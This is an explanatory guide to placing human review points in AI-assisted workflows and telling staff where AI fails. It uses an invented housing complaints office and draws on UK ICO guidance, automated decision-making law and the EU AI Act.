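# Building human review into AI workflows and telling users where the AI fails

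## What a review point is and why AI output needs one

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced, ideally before anyone acts on it. Organisations use it where AI sorts, summarises or drafts material that people rely on, such as medical notes, job applications or letters to customers. They usually also tell those people what the system tends to get wrong. Reviewing the output and explaining the system's weaknesses are both harder than they sound, because current systems' errors often look as polished as their correct output.

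Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, uses AI in its complaints office to summarise incoming letters and draft replies. A tenant sends a two-page letter, mostly about a window that lets in rain and two appointments that the repair crew missed. Halfway down the second page, she adds that black mould now covers the wall beside her son's bed and that he coughs at night. The AI writes a four-line summary that lists the leaking window, the two missed appointments, and her request for an apology and a new date. It then drafts a polite reply that apologises and offers an appointment in three weeks, but neither the summary nor the reply mentions the mould.

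A caseworker now has the summary, the draft and a Send button on her screen, with the original letter one click away. If she opens the letter, she will probably notice the sentence about mould and spend a few minutes rewriting the reply and sending an inspector. If she reads only the summary and the draft, she will see nothing wrong and send the reply. In England that could put the landlord in breach of Awaab's Law. Property118's *Social housing landlords fail to tackle repairs ahead of Awaab's law* reported shortly before the rules came into force that they give social landlords fixed deadlines for dealing with hazardous damp or mould, and only 24 hours for an emergency repair.

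The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the term "critical window" for the time when a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Here, that is the moment before the caseworker presses Send.

Real landlords face the same choice as the fictional office. As Housing Ombudsman, Richard Blakeway investigates complaints against social landlords. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed*, he argues that AI can save landlords time but cannot overcome a flawed operating model.

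### The terms

*AI processing* is any step in which an AI system sorts, extracts, summarises, drafts, scores, decides or acts. The tenant's letter went through two such steps. Neither looks much like a decision, but the summary largely determined what the caseworker would think about. The EDPS likewise notes that the output of decision-support tools often reflects a series of choices the system has already made. Where people rely heavily on such output, the EDPS recommends treating the system as if it operated without human involvement.

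A *review point* is a fixed place in a workflow where a named person checks AI output and can change or stop what follows. A general instruction to "be careful with the AI" is not a review point, and neither is sending a colleague a copy of the reply. The caseworker's screen comes close because she can stop the letter there, but nobody has told her to compare it with the original. She also needs to be able to stop it without getting into trouble. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will object if they are penalized for it.

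A *user* is anyone who acts on AI output in their work, and a *reviewer* is the user or colleague the organisation assigns to check it at a review point. In the complaints office, the caseworker is both, which saves time but means she is checking work she would like to be finished with. The tenant and her son are *affected persons*. The output concerns them, but they are not part of the workflow and never see the summary.

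*Provider* and *deployer* are terms from the EU's AI Act, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Roughly, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. Here a software company is the provider and the housing association is the deployer. An association that built a summariser for its own staff would be both provider and deployer.

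Finally, a *material error* is a mistake that would change a decision, mislead a reader or cause a loss. The missing mould is one, but a misplaced comma usually isn't. A reviewer who spends time on commas has less time to look for material errors.

### Why existing checks fit badly

Organisations already know how to test software and supervise new staff, but neither method carries over to AI output because each relies on something that AI systems don't offer.

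A payroll program that calculates a payslip correctly will do so every time it gets the same data, so a tester can run a fixed set of cases and sign the program off. A language model instead computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls that choice. At temperature zero, the model should always take the most likely token, so the same request should in theory give the same text.

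A model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output repeatable. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at that setting and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. Both are small models from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They also measure wording, which can change without changing the meaning. At temperature zero, the repeated gpt-4o-mini outputs still scored 0.89 out of 1 for vocabulary overlap. Testing is still difficult, because a summary that mentions the mould described in a letter on one run may omit it on the next, and real letters vary far more than repeated test requests do.

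Supervising a trainee works because people make mistakes in recognisable ways. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, vary with fatigue and often come with an "I don't know". A manager learns to read these signs. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. "Random" probably overstates it, because the same essay reports that some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. That pattern could account for the lost mould, but a manager would not learn it from supervising trainees.

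She also loses a cue she may not know she relies on. A trainee who has misunderstood a case tends to write a muddled letter, which makes the manager look twice. AI errors at present are often plausible but false output, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of how US military cadets and the general public respond to AI advice. The reply to the tenant was well written, so it lacked that cue.

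A summariser that tends to drop details from long letters has that tendency on every desk at once, whereas a trainee with a wrong idea about mould spoils the letters on only one. The individual errors vary but the tendency persists, so a flaw can be hard to reproduce in any one letter and still affect thousands of them. Automated systems had this problem long before generative AI. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the EDPS recounts, automated matching of income records led to welfare debt notices without adequate human oversight.

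### Automation bias

Suppose the association does tell its caseworker to check each reply against the letter. She may still not do it properly, for reasons that have little to do with laziness. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error that result:

- An *error of commission* is following wrong output: the draft promises compensation that the association's policy does not allow, and the caseworker sends it.
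- An *error of omission* is missing what the system failed to flag: the summary mentions no health hazard, so the caseworker does not look for one.

Both kinds occurred with older automation in aviation and in monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength and duration of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. The causes the report gives include users overlooking cues that something is wrong, users assuming the system's judgement is better than their own, and people's general preference for mental shortcuts.

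Omissions are probably harder to catch than false sentences, which a reviewer can at least read. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that if an AI system working on a narrow task leaves out a finding, automation bias predicts that the clinician will not find it independently. The paper infers this from earlier research on clinicians, as its own results concern the models. The prediction still fits the complaints office well, because the caseworker would have to look for something that nothing on her screen suggests is missing.

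A more accurate system does not remove the problem and may make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool gets 10 replies in 100 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 8 of them, so 2 bad replies go out. If the provider reduces the tool's errors to 2 in 100 and the reviewer stops checking because there is almost never anything to find, 2 bad replies still go out. Real reviewers are unlikely to stop altogether, so the better tool should still reduce the number of bad replies sent, but an organisation cannot assume it will get the full benefit.

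Making people suspicious does not solve the problem on its own. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that decision-makers may also reject a system's suggestions on principle, and that this too can make outcomes worse. A caseworker who rewrites every draft from scratch gains nothing from the AI and may introduce her own mistakes.

### Approving, monitoring and handling appeals

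How much a person can do about a mistake depends a good deal on when she sees it. A person who must approve each output before it takes effect is commonly said to be *in the loop*. In the complaints office, no reply goes out until the caseworker approves it. This gives her the best chance of helping the tenant, provided she reads the letter. If she accepts the draft mainly because the system produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one, even though her approval is formally required.

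Alternatively, replies go out automatically while someone monitors them and can step in, an arrangement called *on the loop*. Cognizant, an IT services company, uses both arrangements for its internal AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that people must sign off on transactions that meet certain legal, regulatory or ethical criteria, and that the company delegates more as its trust in the agents grows. The system can then flag a transaction that falls outside its scope, and in many cases another agent does the flagging. This saves a great deal of labour, but it makes the person dependent on the flags. Monitoring is therefore particularly likely to miss errors of omission, because a summary with a sentence missing may well not trigger a flag.

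A person who handles appeals comes in after the output has taken effect. She may have full power to correct the case, and the tenant's complaint gives her better information than the caseworker had. But by then the child has been sleeping beside the mould, and the appeal exists only because the tenant noticed a problem and had the energy to write again. Appeals find many errors in this sector. Property118 reports that the Housing Ombudsman upheld 71% of complaints in its 2024–25 review. These complaints were about landlords generally, whether or not they used AI, so the figure doesn't measure AI errors, but it suggests that landlords' own procedures let many mistakes through.

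The usual terminology defines the last position somewhat differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns it to a person *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That person might notice that mould complaints fell suspiciously in the month the summariser was introduced, which no caseworker or appeals handler is well placed to see, but she would not catch the mistake with this tenant's letter. An organisation can combine these positions, and an appeal route is worth having even where a person approves every reply.

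### Why reviews and warnings depend on each other

An organisation uses a *limitations notice* to tell users what the system cannot do, how it fails and what they must check. The notice and the reviews are each close to useless without the other, so writing the notice is part of the same job as setting up reviews, even if it looks like one for the legal department.

If the caseworker has five minutes per letter but no notice of where the system fails, she will check what she would check in a colleague's draft: the tone, the tenant's name, and whether the appointment date falls on a working day. The system may get all of these right. An excellent notice would warn her that details in the middle of long letters often go missing, but she would have no time to look for them if her target left only thirty seconds per reply.

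The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes how the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its errors, while many doctors lacked both the time and the understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS therefore wants training to include examples of the system's actual failures and instructions for responding to them. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists such training with workload limits and explicit authority to override the system.

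Overseers need more than a general warning about over-reliance. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias and understand the system's "capacities and limitations". The second requirement matters more here, because a caseworker who knows only that people trust machines too much still has no reason to turn to page two.

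In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on people working with AI, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule requiring a human in the loop regulates only the appearance of control unless it specifies that person's capability, information, time and incentives. They also argue that unstructured human review can make a stronger system's results worse. Most of the experiments behind that claim tested older systems on classification-style decisions, so it is uncertain how far it applies to drafting letters. Still, it is a reason not to add a reviewer as a formality and assume she can do no harm.

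Organisations should limit how much they rely on even a well-informed reviewer. According to the EDPS checklist, if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. Where review makes sense, the organisation has to update the notice and the check together when the system's failures change. For example, an update from the provider might stop the summariser from losing details in the middle of letters but leave it confusing one tenant's repair history with another's. A caseworker trained on the old version would keep searching page two for missing details and might not notice the mixed-up histories.

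## Finding where AI processing happens in a workflow

The housing association can only place a review point at a step it knows about. Its managers could name the summariser and the reply drafter, because they chose them, but they may not know what happens to a letter before it reaches the summariser. They need a list of every AI step a letter goes through, in order, with a note of who sees the result of each one.

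The procedures manual is a poor basis for a map of the workflow. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that everyday practice follows management's rules only in part, because groups develop their own conventions for getting work done. One of his cases is the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, which was introducing software to predict machine faults. In early tests the software raised many false alarms, and a plant operator had to go to the machine for each one. The operators coped by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent enough to act on. A map of the intended workflow, with an inspection after every warning, would have left out this sorting step.

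### Tracing cases and asking people

The person drawing the map should begin with a batch of real letters and trace each one from arrival to outcome, noting every person and piece of software that handles it. The batch should include awkward ones such as a handwritten letter, an email with photographs and a complaint that never got an answer. She should pick them from the incoming post, because the caseworkers' list will be missing any letters that were dropped before reaching it. It also helps to count letters and cases. If 1,050 letters arrive in a day and the office opens 1,000 cases, she needs to find out what happened to the other 50.

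Software logs can extend this tracing to thousands of letters. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (Jalali, 2026) sets out a framework for teaching students to plan AI into business processes. In the last stage, students use logs to reconstruct the steps that cases actually went through and compare them with the intended workflow. This can reveal, for example, that some cases bypass an AI step. But logs cover only the systems that write them, so the case system's logs won't show that a caseworker copied a letter into a chatbot on her phone.

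The next step is therefore to interview the people who do the work, preferably with one of the traced letters on the screen, and ask them to show what they do with it. Useful questions include what they open first and what they hardly ever open. A few interviews can reveal a lot if they cover different roles. At the car plant, Herrmann interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. From these interviews and company documents, he identified 77 challenges in introducing the software.

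The next step after the interviews is to list the AI features in software the association has already bought. The case management system, the email program, the phone system and the document scanner may each contain some, and probably no single person knows them all. The IT team can see which features are on, whoever manages the contracts knows what the association pays for, and the providers can answer questions about the rest. A spam filter that uses a trained model counts as AI processing, even if the office has had it for ten years and nobody thinks of it as AI.

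### Tools that staff use without approval

The last step is to ask about AI tools that won't appear in any inventory. *Shadow AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, defines shadow AI as employees' use of AI for everyday tasks without their employer's knowledge, approval or oversight. Surveys suggest that it is common, but their estimates differ. In October 2025 Censuswide surveyed 2,003 UK employees for Microsoft, and 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions*. A survey by the security company KnowBe4 put the share of UK workers at 55%, according to TechRadar's *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*. Microsoft sells approved alternatives and KnowBe4 sells security training, so both have a reason to publicise large numbers.

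Managers use unapproved AI too. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools*, reports a survey by the company TrustedTech in which 62% of UK senior leaders used such tools, against 31% of employees below decision-maker level. This is another company survey, and the association can't infer its own rate from any of them. Still, even at 31%, an office of twelve would have three or four people using unapproved AI. Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026) reports a poll of 500 UK managers, directors and executives in which 48% knew or suspected that this was happening in their organisation. But the association can't identify which letters are involved from a suspicion alone.

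People admit to using unapproved AI for tasks close to the daily work of a complaints office. In Microsoft's survey, 49% used it to draft or answer workplace messages. Asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools from private life and 28% said their company offered no approved option. Those answers suggest that most people aren't trying to get away with anything and may talk about their use if asked about the task. Asking "How did you get from this letter to this note?" will probably reveal more than "Do you use unapproved AI?", especially if the association has promised not to punish honest answers. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, also calls for evidence from employees alongside formal records, because the records may miss unofficial use.

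### What to record for each step

Every AI step on the map needs the same six entries:

- the input, such as the whole letter or only its first page;
- the operation, in a plain verb such as "removes", "ranks" or "drafts";
- the output;
- who sees the output, going by what people actually open;
- what happens next if no person does anything;
- until when someone can undo the result.

Jalali asks students planning a new AI component for similar information: which part of the existing process it would replace or support, which people and systems it would affect, what goes in and out, and where control passes from one person or system to another. An organisation already running AI can work backwards to fill in the same details.

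Wu and colleagues ask whether someone can correct an error before serious harm occurs, which is a stricter test than whether the software has an undo button. The time limit listed for undoing the draft reply should therefore be "until Send", because a second letter correcting the first could come too late for the tenant.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has a longer template that covers human oversight more broadly, and its users may change or leave out whatever doesn't fit their case. That makes sense for a long form, but when there are only six entries, it is better to fill in all of them and write "nobody" where nobody sees the output, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody considered the question.

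A single workflow can combine several AI and human steps, as a published UK government record shows. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers state benefits, scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day that are not its own forms. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two AI tools that DWP uses to read them. One looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, such as mentions of self-harm or domestic abuse, and the other sorts the remaining letters by theme, such as a change of address. Staff check a daily list of the people the first tool has flagged, and they can call up the original scan. Ordinary casework also continues, so a letter that the first tool misses should still reach someone, though perhaps later.

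The DWP counts two tools, but a map of its system would have at least four steps, because software first converts handwriting into machine-readable text and then redacts personal data. The DWP reports high precision for the conversion, but if the software misread a crucial word, both tools would work from the wrong text and the staff checking the daily list would never see that letter. Preparatory steps like these are easy to leave off a map because they seem to be part of scanning.

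### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

An organisation can be sincerely mistaken about whether a person decides anything in its workflow. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published good evidence of this in *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. *Recruitment rewired* draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

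The ICO talked to 37 employers, 16 by video and 21 by correspondence, according to its *Introduction* to the report. It looked for employers likely to be using automated recruitment tools by searching the web, customer case studies on more than ten tool providers' websites, and employers' own privacy notices and careers pages. It then chose employers from a range of sectors, using a range of providers, at different recruitment stages. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also read documents such as risk assessments and records of how the employers processed personal data.

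The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles. The tools scored applications, games, personality tests and interview answers, usually before the candidate had spoken to anyone. One company received around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring times and brought better-performing candidates to the final stages.

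Most employers regarded the tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO judged that 16 of the 37 were probably making decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, the legal test of whether a person has real influence over the result. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter includes a case study in which a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though she clicked the button.

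On the map, "who sees it" can therefore have different answers within a single step. The manager sees the green candidates' answers but, in practice, not those of the red candidates. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable at rejection. Mistakes are also least likely to be discovered there, because the employer never meets the people it rejects.

Employers who wrongly believed that a person was deciding had therefore not put in place the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, although many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. Many had also not fully checked their outcomes for bias, and most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed was too general for candidates to understand what was happening to their data. All 16 employers have since committed to acting on the regulator's recommendations, according to the ICO's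 *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

The ICO picked employers that it expected to be using such tools, so its figure of 16 out of 37, or 43%, is weak evidence about employers in general. It did not audit the employers and relied on what they chose to show it. It also did not study outcomes, such as how many good candidates the tools turned away, and it named no employers or tools, so outsiders can't easily check its judgements. The evidence is still fairly strong that employers can misjudge their own workflows, because showing this depends less on a representative sample.

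### Steps that are easy to miss

Filters are easy to miss because nobody sees what they remove. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a recruitment tool that scores candidates and sends everyone below a pass mark a prewritten rejection. The hiring managers never deal with the rejected candidates, so if someone asks them how AI affects their work, they will describe only what it does to the candidates who remain.

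The ICO treats fixed screening questions differently. If a candidate answers "no" when asked whether she has the right to work in the UK, the tool rejects her under a rule that a person set in advance, and the ICO does not consider this an automated decision. The map should still include such rules, since a candidate who ticks the wrong box is rejected all the same, but it should mark them as rules because ordinary software tests work on them.

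Rankings are harder to recognise because officially they remove nobody. In the same ICO example, the tool ranks the candidates who pass, and managers interview those at the top and reject the others without considering every application. The ICO counts these rejections as automated too. A DWP tool has a milder effect, changing the order in which staff read messages. The DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes how the tool flags benefit claimants' messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those first. It covers two million messages a month and replaced manual flagging that took over 24 hours, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). This helps the people it flags correctly, but an urgent message without a flag may wait behind less urgent ones. How much that matters depends on how far down the list staff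 get in a day, so the map should include that figure.

A summary becomes a problem when people stop opening the original, which can happen gradually without anyone deciding it. The case system's logs may show how often caseworkers open the letter before they reply. Wu and colleagues describe a less obvious form of the problem in survey research, where an AI interviewer rephrases questions and chooses follow-ups. A researcher who sees only the sorted answers doesn't know what the respondents were asked, so her final approval provides little assurance. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the path each interview took so that researchers can inspect it.

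A software update can also add AI to a step that had none. Suppose the provider of the case management system adds an automatic summary to the top of every tenant's file. Nobody at the association chose it or was trained to use it, but it saves time, so half the office may be relying on it within a week. The association can make this less likely by asking providers to announce new AI features in advance and leave them off until a named person turns them on. It should also compare the caseworkers' screens before and after each major update, because release notes are long and few people read them.

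### The map of the complaints office

The invented complaints office receives 1,050 letters a day. AI first removes 50 of them as duplicates or spam. It then labels the other 1,000 by urgency, summarises them and drafts replies, and a caseworker presses Send. The map looks like this:

| AI step | Input | Operation | Output | Who sees it | Next step without a person | Can be undone until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
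| Filter | 1,050 letters | Removes apparent duplicates and spam | 50 letters removed, 1,000 kept | Nobody sees the 50 | The 50 get no case and no reply | The system deletes them, if anyone thinks to look |
| Urgency label | 1,000 letters | Sorts by urgency | A label on each letter | Caseworker | The label sets the letter's place in the queue | A repair deadline passes |
| Summary | 1,000 letters | Condenses the text | A few lines per letter | Caseworker, who may not open the letter | Drafting begins | Send |
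| Draft reply | 1,000 letters and their summaries | Writes an answer | A draft per letter | Caseworker | Nothing, as the draft waits | Send |

The filter makes the first decision about every letter, and no reviewer sees the ones it removes. Before drawing this table, the association could have missed this and said in good faith that a person approves everything the AI does, because a caseworker approves every reply. A manager may have approved the filter's settings when the association installed it, but that doesn't make her a reviewer. The ICO makes the same point about people who configure recruitment tools, because they do their work long before a decision about any particular person.

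The filter's mistakes are also reported unevenly. Caseworkers see the advertisements it lets through and tell someone, but the office hears nothing when it removes a real complaint. Managers who rely on staff feedback will therefore hear only that the filter is too lenient, and may well make it stricter.

Suppose the tenant with the leaking window gets no useful answer and writes again, copying most of her first letter and adding that her son is now in hospital. The filter might remove the second letter as a duplicate because the two are nearly identical. People who write twice often do so because the first attempt failed, so some of the most serious letters look like duplicates. If the filter wrongly removed one letter a day, the office would lose about 250 in a working year.

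### When to draw a new map

The map describes the workflow as it was when someone traced the letters, and it becomes less accurate as the provider and the office make changes. The DWP, for example, reviewed the outputs of its letter-reading tools daily after launch and used the results to refine their thresholds, the cut-off points for assigning a label. A new threshold changes which letters people see, even though the steps on the map stay the same. The department also expects to retrain the tools when something changes, such as the type of form.

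The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers how and when to update a published record. For an internal map, sensible triggers include:

- a new model, setting or threshold in any AI step;
- a major update to any program that handles letters;
- a new kind of input, such as complaints by voice message;
- a large change in the number of letters or staff;
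- an error that the map cannot explain.

The association should also set a regular review date, perhaps once a year, even if none of these events seems to have happened, because habits can change gradually. If the number of letters doubles and caseworkers stop opening the originals, the "who sees it" column becomes wrong even though the software hasn't changed.

Sometimes, instead of drawing a complete new map, somebody can trace a few recent letters, ask two or three caseworkers to show how they work now, and repeat the count of letters against cases. If the daily gap has grown from 50 to 80, the first step is to read the missing letters.

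## Reviews and notices required by law and by AI providers

Before the association decides where it would like people to check the AI's work, it should mark the steps where a check or a notice is already called for on its map of where AI acts on letters in the complaints office. Some of these checks and notices are required by law, some are required by an AI provider's terms and some are only official advice. Beside each step, the association should write which kind applies, when it takes effect and which version of the text the association read. If the law requires a person to consider every case, the association can't choose to check only one in twenty.

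The rules depend on the country and on how the output affects people. The invented association works in England, so UK data protection law already covers how it handles tenants' letters. A similar landlord in Dublin or Rotterdam would have to follow the EU's AI Act as well as EU data protection law.

### The UK's three questions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They generally allow ADM if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the old Article 22 banned it with narrow exceptions.

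The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance that the regulator published on 31 March, asks three questions:

1. Is a system making a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision significant, meaning that it has a legal effect or a similarly serious one?
3. Is the decision solely automated?

The ADM rules apply only if all three answers are yes. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines "decision" broadly as an outcome reached after some analysis that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. Fixed rules that a person set in advance don't count. To judge whether a decision is significant, the ICO tells organisations to consider its effect on things such as a person's health, finances and access to housing. The same kind of decision may be significant for some people but not others, and an organisation that can't reliably tell who is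 significantly affected should apply the safeguards to everyone.

The third question is the hardest. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The draft guidance gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
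- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants people to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO uses "must" for this timing but "should" for the five criteria. Missing one criterion may therefore not be a breach in itself, but it weakens any claim that a person made the decision. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

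The articles are binding law, but the criteria are still the regulator's draft interpretation of them. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that final guidance would follow in the summer, but no final version had appeared by late November. The ICO's *Technology* page now gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ADM guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably not before 2027 according to Mondaq, and courts will have to take it into account. The association should therefore write "draft, March 2026" beside the criteria on its map and check for a final version in the new year.

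### The complaints office under the UK test

The filter that removes 50 letters a day probably meets all three conditions. It evaluates what each letter says, and nobody reads or acts on the ones it removes. This is trivial for a company advertising double glazing but serious for the mother whose son is in hospital, and the office can't tell their letters apart without reading them. A lawyer could argue that the filter only sorts post and decides nothing about a tenant, so the association should take legal advice on this step first.

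The urgency label resembles one of the ICO's examples, a hospital system that predicts how urgently patients need care and ranks them. The ICO counts that as automated decision-making (ADM) if there is no meaningful human involvement. A caseworker sees the label on each tenant's letter only after it has set the letter's place in the queue. The effect is small if the queue moves within hours, but a wait past a repair deadline could harm someone.

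The ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is usually out of scope, because it rarely has a significant effect on anyone. A summary of a complaint doesn't decide anything by itself either, but it can undermine the human review that follows. A caseworker who reads only the summary has not taken the relevant data into account, as the fifth criterion requires, so her click on Send may not count as meaningful involvement.

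The association can now add two columns to its map:

| AI step | Result of the UK test | What to mark as required |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Probably a significant, solely automated decision for some tenants | The legal safeguards, or a person who decides before a letter is removed |
| Urgency label | Probably the same, if the wait could harm someone | The legal safeguards, or a person who sets the order |
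| Summary | Not a decision by itself | Access to the original letter for whoever decides |
| Draft reply | Significant if it refuses or delays an important repair | The legal safeguards, unless a caseworker who meets the criteria considers every such reply |

Article 22C sets out the safeguards, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The information must concern the particular case, so a general privacy notice isn't enough. When the organisation delivers the decision, it must also explain how to challenge it. The filter fails the first requirement, because a tenant whose letter disappears doesn't know there is anything to contest. For apparent duplicates, the office could send an automatic message saying that it has treated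 the letter as a copy of an earlier one and explaining how to reach a person if that is wrong.

The ICO warns organisations not to confuse *human involvement*, which takes place during a decision, with *human intervention*, a review that the affected person requests after an automated decision. The reviewer who intervenes needs much the same authority and training as one involved during the decision, along with all the data the system used and any new evidence from the affected person. The ICO also recommends tracking how often these reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

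Data protection law gives an organisation one month to respond to such a challenge, or three if the case is complex and it explains the delay. That is far too slow when a child is sleeping beside mould and the landlord has 24 hours to make an emergency repair, so the association needs a shorter deadline of its own.

Tenants' letters often mention illness, and health information is special category data under the UK GDPR. An organisation may base automated decision-making on such data, even partly, only under narrow conditions. The ICO lists these as explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. An urgency label that takes account of "he coughs at night" is more useful to the tenant than one that ignores it, but harder to use lawfully without human review. That is a strong reason to have someone confirm the order of the queue.

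### What the EU asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act's detailed oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit checks and some decisions about public benefits, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that summarises repair complaints is probably not high-risk, but one that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for housing support could be.

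These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use.

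Article 13 requires providers to supply high-risk systems with instructions for use. These must cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions therefore contain most of the information needed for a limitations notice. But they go to the deployer as an organisation, and a caseworker may never see them unless somebody adapts them for her use.

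Article 14 of the Act, as published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five things the overseer must be able to do under the adopted text: understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it or override it, and stop the system safely. If a summariser hid the original letter, staff would find it very difficult to interpret the output correctly, however well the deployer had trained them.

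Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. If a deployer uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, it must tell those people. Each of these duties can go on the map now with its future date. A deployer that buys software in 2026 without asking for the Article 13 information could face high costs in 2027.

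Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission wanted to move this responsibility to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on organisations. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the law requires no specific outcome, so organisations do not have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

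Even so, Article 4 comes close to requiring a basic limitations notice for ordinary office tools. Okdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* reports a Commission example in which employees use ChatGPT to write advertising or translate texts. Their employer should tell them about specific risks, including hallucinations (statements the model makes up). The landlord in Rotterdam should do the same for caseworkers who use a drafting tool. A general warning might satisfy the article.

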